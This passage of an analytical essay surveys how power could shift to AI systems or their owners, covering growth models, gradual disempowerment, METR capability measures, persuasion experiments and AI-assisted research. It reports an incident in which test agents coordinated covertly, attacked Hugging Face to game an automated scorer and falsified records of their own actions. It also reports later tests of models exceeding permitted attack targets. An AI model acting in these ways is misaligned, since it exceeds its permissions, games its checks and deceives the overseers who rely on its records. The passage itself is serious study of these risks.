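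Trade does not reliably prevent war between states either. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Bales cites economic research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make war more likely because no single partner is essential. He infers that trade might be most likely to prevent war if there were only one advanced AI system. That conflicts with his other hope that humans could ally with some AI systems against others.

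*Of, For, and By the People* (2017), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warns that if machines could be legal persons, people could use them to escape liability for harm. A company might assign a dangerous task to an AI system that owned almost nothing, so that injured people could recover little by suing. Salib and Goldstein's plan would therefore need rules about who pays when an AI system cannot.

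Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems political rights, either as citizens of existing democracies or in a democratic AI state, because democracies have rarely fought one another. But a system that could copy itself might multiply its votes. According to Lake and Wan, bargaining theorists attribute the peace between democracies to their open politics, which lets rivals judge their intentions. Elections among AI systems whose reasoning nobody could follow would not provide that openness.

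Humans could also lose their influence even if property rights worked as intended. AI systems that earned more than people and saved most of their income might eventually own most of the economy without attacking anyone or breaking a contract.

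## Economic models of who gains control

One group can end up with most of the world's wealth without attacking anyone, if its wealth grows faster than everyone else's for long enough. The group could be the people of one country, using AI to gain power over other humans, or it could be AI systems themselves. Economic history gives some idea of how large such differences in growth can become.

### Past accelerations in growth

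In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He concluded that humanity has passed through three modes of growth, each with its own steady rate. In his preferred version of the model, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

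The evidence cannot support such a precise forecast. A second curve fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, and it gives a next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson also checked what each curve would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century, while the second curve predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred curve predicted only 22-fold. His preferred curve also implies growth of more than 5% a year by 2020, but actual growth in the 2010s was about 3% a year.

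The early data are very sparse. Hanson had 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC. Nobody measured output for most of the period, so the figures come from population estimates and the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". *A note on historical economic growth* adds that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration, with no distinct modes. Even if there were three modes, there would be only two transitions between them, which is too few to establish a pattern.

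The safer conclusion is that growth has sped up enormously at least once, since the Industrial Revolution, and could do so again. Faster growth would affect the balance of power by turning a short head start into a large lead. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one six months behind the other. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader is about 1% richer. If it doubles every year, the leader is 41% richer, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as rich.

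### The dominance doctrine

Some strategists and AI executives expect a head start in AI to let one state dominate all the others. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine and reconstruct it in three steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research. The leader's progress speeds up, and the gap between it and its rivals widens.
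2. The leader's AI systems develop new weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, missile shields and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces.
3. The leader uses these weapons, or threatens to, in order to shut down every rival AI programme.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for "complete world domination". A state could have this advantage without using it. In a milder version of the doctrine, a coalition of democracies stays ahead and then presses other states to accept limits on their programmes.

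The first step depends on what limits AI research. If the main limit is a shortage of good researchers, AI systems could remove it quickly. If it is chips and electricity, the leader has to build factories and power stations, which gives others time to catch up. Amadori and colleagues report that supporters of the doctrine expect AI to ease these limits too, by designing better chips and speeding up their production.

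Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the second step. North Korea has a tiny economy, but a stronger state would hesitate to attack unless it was confident of destroying or intercepting nearly every warhead. The winner of an AI race would need the same confidence about Russian and Chinese missiles, including those on submarines, and it could not test its defences fully before relying on them.

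*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* treats AI more as something that alters the sources of national power Organski identified than as a single decisive capability. For example, a country with a shrinking workforce might use AI to replace the missing workers. The argument is conceptual and does not establish which country would gain most. By Organski's reasoning, AI that helped a challenger catch up with the leader could also make war more likely without giving anyone dominance.

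### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also get so far ahead economically that it didn't need to threaten anyone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

The basic arithmetic compares the leader's output with everyone else's combined. If the leader grows by 20% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, then after t years:

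leader's output ÷ output elsewhere = starting ratio × (1.20 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ

A country with 25% of world output, roughly the American share, starts with a ratio of 1 to 3 between its output and the rest of the world's. To reach 90%, it needs a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times higher. The ratio rises by about 16.5% a year, so this takes about 22 years. The table shows how the number of years changes if other countries also speed up.

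| Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader has half | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 22 |
| 10% | 13 | 38 |
| 15% | 26 | 77 |
| 20% | never | never |

In the last row, both sides grow at the same rate and the leader's share stays at 25% forever. How long a difference in growth rates lasts matters as much as its size. If the leader grew by 20% a year for five years before the others matched that rate, its share would rise to 42% and stay there.

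The leader can pull ahead without anyone else becoming poorer. In the first row, output elsewhere nearly doubles in 22 years, while the leader's grows 55-fold. No large economy has ever sustained such growth. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, partly by adopting technology that other countries had already developed.

Davidson's own argument relies on growth that keeps accelerating, rather than on a fixed difference in growth rates. He assumes that once AI systems and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and whichever country starts out largest eventually produces nearly everything.

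He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much. The objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* concerns how much output rises when every input to production doubles. Suppose people and machines could build more of every input. If doubling them all exactly doubled output, growth would be steady. If output slightly less than doubled, growth would eventually slow down, and if it slightly more than doubled, growth would accelerate without limit. Nobody can measure this relationship precisely enough today to know which case would apply after AGI.

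One objection Davidson raises himself is that if countries trade freely, the largest trading bloc grows fastest, so a country with 25% of output could not outgrow the other 75%. It would need more than half. He thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying American output relative to everyone else's by eight would turn a ratio of 1 to 3 into 8 to 3, or about 73% of the total. But Britain started with only about 1% of world output, so it could multiply its share by eight without displacing much of the rest of the world, which a country that already produces a quarter of world output cannot do.

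A country that produced over half of world output would still need other countries. For instance, no country can make advanced chips alone, since the most advanced chip-making machines come from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept a temporary loss of output, or cut its ties gradually, if it expected to dominate within a few years.

The spread of technology worries him more. Other countries can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself. If American companies had the best AI systems, he expects they would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and its economy would grow more slowly. He concludes that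 one country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led group of allies, which would already have more than half of world output, is more likely to attempt this than a single country.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know anything worth leaking. This would make spying harder, but it would not stop a foreign buyer from taking a robot apart to learn how it was made.

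Physical limits might also slow the leader. The United States uses about a sixth of the world's energy. If its energy use grew 55-fold along with its output, it would need about nine times as much as the whole world uses now. It could need much less if growth came mostly from software and better designs. Davidson considers space as a longer-term source of energy, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could make its lead permanent.

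He deliberately leaves out military responses, although 22 years would give rivals plenty of time for them. In the bargaining model, a side that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight early. It would also have options short of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival AI project that seemed close to giving its owner dominance. Weaker states could also form an alliance and refuse to sell the leader minerals, chips or machinery.

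A single company would be even less likely to succeed. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at around $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of it would have to double its holdings nine times to overtake everyone else. If its lead in AI lasted nine months, its factories and robots would have to double every month, but Davidson expects them to double about once a year soon after AGI. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene.

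### When wages lose their share

Other economists have modelled how income is divided *within* an economy that AI transforms. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh break human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing becomes cheaper, machines take over increasingly complex tasks.

Wages then depend on which of two effects is stronger. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the tasks that remain, while investment in machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. Labour starts with 66% of income in the simulations. If machines can eventually do every task, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, while output ends up growing by about 18% a year. If the hardest tasks can never be automated, wages can keep rising. In another scenario, a burst of automation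 lowers wages, which recover once investment catches up.

Wages collapse under full automation because no employer has reason to pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. If a machine can do an accountant's work for $2 an hour, the accountant can charge no more than that. But Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that output would grow so much faster than wages that a government could, in principle, compensate everyone who lost out.

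The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, a worker's pay settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them, so wages need not collapse. But labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing while the number of workers does not.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies that labour keeps a share if some essential physical work is impossible to automate. Its main result uses a standard formula for output:

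output = technology × (mental work)^(1 − β) × (physical work)^β

With this formula, each kind of work earns a fixed share of income in a competitive market, whatever the quantities. If β is 0.2 and only people can do the physical work, workers receive 20% of income even when machines do all the thinking. But the share is fixed only because of the formula chosen. If robots or better designs made it easy to get by with less human physical work, the workers' share would shrink as mental work became abundant. If doing so were very hard, their share would grow, because their work would limit total output. The 20% result also depends on physical work remaining impossible to automate, not just difficult.

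Even if labour's share of income fell to zero, that alone would not give machines power over humans. Suppose an economy of 100 pays 60 in wages and 40 to the owners of capital. After automation, it produces 1,000 and pays 20 in wages and 980 to owners. People still receive all of the income, but a much smaller group may receive most of it. These models therefore describe some humans gaining power over others.

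### How influence could pass to AI systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose this influence without any AI system trying to take it. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A government that starves its people soon lacks taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

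Households account for about 70% of American spending, so companies mostly produce what people want. People can pay for it mainly because they work. If AI systems do the work and make decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, companies have less reason to serve people. A company that insists on human approval for these decisions may lose out to one that doesn't. Young people also have less reason to learn skills that machines will soon have, which leaves employers even more dependent on AI.

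**Culture.** Harmful ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, mostly harmless precedent in "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. News stories and online posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and users could then type a few lines of text to get other companies' models to imitate it.

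Governments need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies, ran its offices with AI and policed the streets with machines would need far less cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, as it found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions, which suggests that it matters whether such institutions exist before the oil revenue arrives.

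They also explain why one institution might fail to correct another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money again. But they would depend on the state for it, while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could also spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying against any limits.

The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live better than today but have less and less say over the economy's direction. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment resembles what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment resembles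 what he calls incapacitation.

### Running assets and owning them

The arithmetic of one country outgrowing the others also applies to assets that AI systems run, such as companies, investment funds and factories. Suppose these make up 1% of all assets and grow by 30% a year, while the rest grow by 3%. AI systems would run 10% of all assets after about 10 years, so the change might look minor for the first decade, but they would run half after about 20 years and 90% after about 29.

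Part of the 30% could come from owners handing AI systems assets that people used to run. If total assets grew by only 3% a year and these transfers made up the rest of the increase, AI systems would run half of all assets after about 17 years.

But whoever runs an asset doesn't necessarily own it. The investment company BlackRock manages more than $10 trillion, nearly all of which belongs to its clients, who keep most of the returns and can move their money elsewhere. People whose wealth was managed by AI systems would have the same rights, so AI systems could run 90% of the world's assets while humans still owned all of them.

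Those rights are useful only if people can exercise them. An owner might be unable to dismiss an AI manager because people no longer understood the business, or because every competitor used AI and a human manager would bankrupt the firm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, and counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. The share of assets that AI systems run is therefore less informative than the share that owners could still take back. If the law let AI systems own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, this distinction would partly disappear.

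### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems keep the money they make, because a company can compete perfectly well when that money goes to its shareholders. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over.

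He makes a similar argument about culture. AI systems may write most of what people read, but people with money will still decide what to pay for. He accepts that governments could come to neglect their citizens, but asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He expects power to pass to a few people instead. He guesses, without a model, that if AI systems do what their owners want, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

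Davidson also built a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 companies and several blocs of countries compete, and AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power give their users an advantage. These users adopt beliefs that justify the arrangement, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects. People who object use AI less, and so become a smaller, poorer minority.

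In a discussion titled *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even AI representatives completely loyal to their owners might not prevent the outcome. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or make threats and commitments so elaborate that a settlement became harder. He was unsure which was more likely. Davidson is more hopeful because only a few companies and governments would have to agree, and they would deal with each other repeatedly.

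The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out political conflict. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can choose not to go through. People also act on what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank is going bankrupt leads customers to withdraw their savings, which ruins the bank. Workers and voters who expected to lose their influence might organise against AI long before they lost it.

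Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that the pressures on each institution would weaken the others. This explains why resistance might fail, but neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong it would be. Jedlička allows that conflict could push events in several directions. For example, people could ban some uses of AI, or a frightened government could hand more power to its security services. Resistance would have the best chance early on, while employers and governments still needed people.

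The first losses may be hard to notice because people and AI systems will work together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with mixed teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If a mixed team wrote news articles more cheaply than human journalists, it could replace them even if its articles reflected its human members' values less well. Every team would still employ people, so employment figures might not show the change.

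### A dominant state that depends on AI

Some people in the AI industry expect humans to give up control. *The Silent Consensus*, a November 2026 essay by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. Similar decisions across the economy could end human control of it, even if no AI system rebelled and no owner wanted that result. Ball uses "silent consensus" to describe the mostly unspoken belief that this is inevitable, or at least very hard to avoid.

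He rejects it. He concedes that no "we" controls the world today, since billions of people pursue different goals, but argues that humans collectively still have primacy. He bases their claim to it on having built civilisation rather than on superior intelligence, since he expects machines to become more intelligent than people. A citizen, he argues, does not lose his standing because his neighbour has better judgement. This gives people a reason to want to stay in charge, but by itself it does not reduce the pressure on Ball's imaginary company.

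The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes the same attitude in San Francisco in *Handing over humanity*. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. She asks when most of humanity would have agreed to such a handover. Her evidence comes from conversations during her first few weeks in the city, which show only that some people building AI hold this view.

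Competition between states could have the same effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to give AI systems more authority over defence, diplomacy and economic planning because rivals that did so would gain an advantage. Davidson thinks a small group could use obedient AI systems to seize a country and then to outgrow the rest of the world. The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner keeps control of its AI systems. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the winning state would remain stable internally.

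The two outcomes can overlap closely, as in the example of the country growing by 20% a year. Suppose people run its whole economy at the start, the part they run grows by 3% a year, and AI systems run everything added beyond that. After 22 years the country produces about 90% of world output, but people run less than 4% of its economy, so its AI systems run about 87% of world output. A historian of hegemony might consider this the largest success of any state in history, but whether its citizens or leaders had gained any power would depend on whether they could still overrule the AI systems running the economy.

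## What current AI systems can do and what they control

An economy run by AI systems is still hypothetical, but there is evidence about four properties of existing systems that are easy to confuse. Capability is what a system can do. Authority is what people allow it to decide. Resources are the money, computers and property it holds. Resistance to correction is its ability to stop people from changing its instructions or switching it off. An accountant may have the skill to steal from her employer and permission to sign cheques, but her employer can still dismiss her. Most measurements of AI so far concern capability.

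### Measuring tasks by how long people take

The best-known measure is the time horizon. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR pays experts in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a large set of tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. The system itself usually finishes several times faster than a person. The calculation fits a curve of this form to each system's results:

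chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months. The table shows three recent models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The values are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file.

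| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. The 80% horizon, still little more than an hour, is more relevant to how much work people could hand over without checking it. The confidence intervals are very wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best systems. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

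Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse at work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, but its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

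METR has never claimed that its tasks represent ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the experts who set the times knew as little about each project as a newly hired contractor would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on real work is large and growing. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

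Naam's data are closer to real work, but staff choose which tasks to give an AI system. If they try harder tasks as the system improves, its success rate may stay level while its ability rises. He also has little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Neither measure is much evidence of how AI would perform in a struggle for power, in which people would be trying to make it fail.

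### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion is closer to power-over than any of these tasks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

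The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the comparison group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
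| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This cut the AI's lead by about a third, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

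AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

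The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Relative to the comparison group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision. One conversation therefore has little lasting influence. People who consult the same AI system every day might be affected more, but the experiments did not test this.

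Researchers also assigned the positions that the AI systems argued for, so the results are direct evidence of what a campaign or government could do with AI but only indirect evidence of what a system with its own aims could do. Hackenburg and colleagues expect influence to pass to whoever has the best systems, or to the companies that build them, which can decide what their models will argue for. They also think AI could help small charities and activists that cannot afford professional persuaders.

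### Culture among AI agents

According to the cultural explanation of human dominance, groups that build on one another's discoveries matter more than clever individuals. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents in groups build on one another's discoveries.

*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that agents developed new languages while working together, and that newcomers could learn some of these languages. Only fairly strong models could invent a language, but weaker models could learn one, much like the chimpanzees and bumblebees that learned a skill they had failed to invent. This gives AI agents what the experiment's report calls the foundations of cumulative culture, though passing one invented language to newcomers is not yet a series of improvements. Agents would also be harder to supervise if they used a language that people could not read.

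*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to showing accumulation. Agents in a simulated world had to survive, and could leave artefacts for others to use. In some conditions they extended earlier creations over several steps and set up rules and institutions, while in others their societies collapsed or stopped developing. Scale, intelligence and creativity were not enough for accumulation, which also required the population to stay alive, the agents to cope with the amount of information, and earlier work to remain accessible.

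In both experiments, people designed and ran the simulated world. Language models also learn from human writing, so agents that set up a council may be repeating what they have read about councils. Better evidence of independent culture would be a technique that groups of agents had improved over many generations. It would need to be useful outside the simulation and be something that neither people nor a single agent had found.

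### AI systems that help build their successors

AI companies already use their systems to develop better ones. METR examined this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

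People still directed the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI work would soon contribute more. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company as much.

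Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

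A speed-up is not necessarily self-sustaining. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. In their basic model, it requires

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The direct effect is how much easier or harder new improvements are to find as algorithms get better. It is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The part in brackets is the help that better AI gives to research.

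Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of algorithms on AI ability is 0.5 and the effect of AI ability on research is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so progress would slow down unless people kept adding resources. If more useful AI raised the effect on research to 1.4, the total would be 0.4 + (0.5 × 1.4) = 1.1, and progress would accelerate even without added resources.

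To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports suggested that the gain had been about 9% per point since AI agents that write software arrived. Over ten points, productivity would grow about fourfold at 15% per point and about 2.4-fold at 9%. They concluded that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet self-sustaining, though they called the calculation rough.

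METR's later finding does not contradict this, because Anthropic could move twice as fast with AI's help and still depend on more computing power every year. Cunningham and colleagues also say the feedback could stall if there is too little data or computing power for experiments, or if AI systems lack the "taste" to choose good research questions. The systems' poor results on METR's tasks requiring judgement are consistent with a lack of taste. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

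Even a self-sustaining acceleration might improve only a narrow range of abilities, such as scoring well on tests of AI research. A broader acceleration would very quickly increase what AI could do, but the model has no term for who decides how that ability is used.

### Work and decisions that people have handed over

The laboratories report that AI now does much of their work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the September figures.

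OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

The share of code measures labour rather than authority. A speechwriter may write every word of a president's speech, but the president decides whether to give it. The 26% figure is more relevant to authority because leading a project involves making choices. It would be even more informative to know how often a person overruled Claude, and whether that person understood the work well enough to judge it.

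Use in the rest of the economy is lower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% over eight months. The survey counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan, so it can show how widely AI is spreading but not how many decisions people have handed to AI.

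Governments have also handed over some decisions, occasionally to systems much simpler than today's AI. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically compared welfare payments with averaged annual incomes and demanded money from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme had real power over people, but it had no way to prevent courts and campaigners from eventually stopping it. The government repaid the money.

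An AI system's official title can exaggerate its power. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public contracts, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella. Military use may matter more. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in American military systems and that the Pentagon was using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. This shows that the military relied on Claude, but not whether officers treated its output as advice or as a decision.

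### What AI systems hold, and the Hugging Face incident

AI systems still do not legally own the computers they run on or the money they earn. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, but the developer kept control of the wallet. Measured by legal ownership, no resources have passed from humans to AI, though a large amount has passed to the people who own AI companies.

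However, an AI system can use resources it does not own, and in July 2026 AI agents did so without permission. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises when a large group of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, with six days of access at OpenAI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

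Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. The agents adopted common signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage the work. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to learn something for the group, and the group reached results that no agent could have reached alone.

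The motive seems to have been narrow. An error in the exercises gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The incident ended without a confrontation. Many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. People evidently could have stopped the agents, but only if they had known what was happening. Some agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a mild form of resistance to correction,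 since people rely on such records to discover what went wrong.

The investigation had limits. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential material. Still, the incident is strong evidence that large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves against their instructions. It is much weaker evidence about a lasting shift in power, because a test score would have satisfied the agents' goal and they depended throughout on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

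OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI found the opposite ranking when it tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A good result in one test is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave in another situation.

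### Pauses and shelved releases

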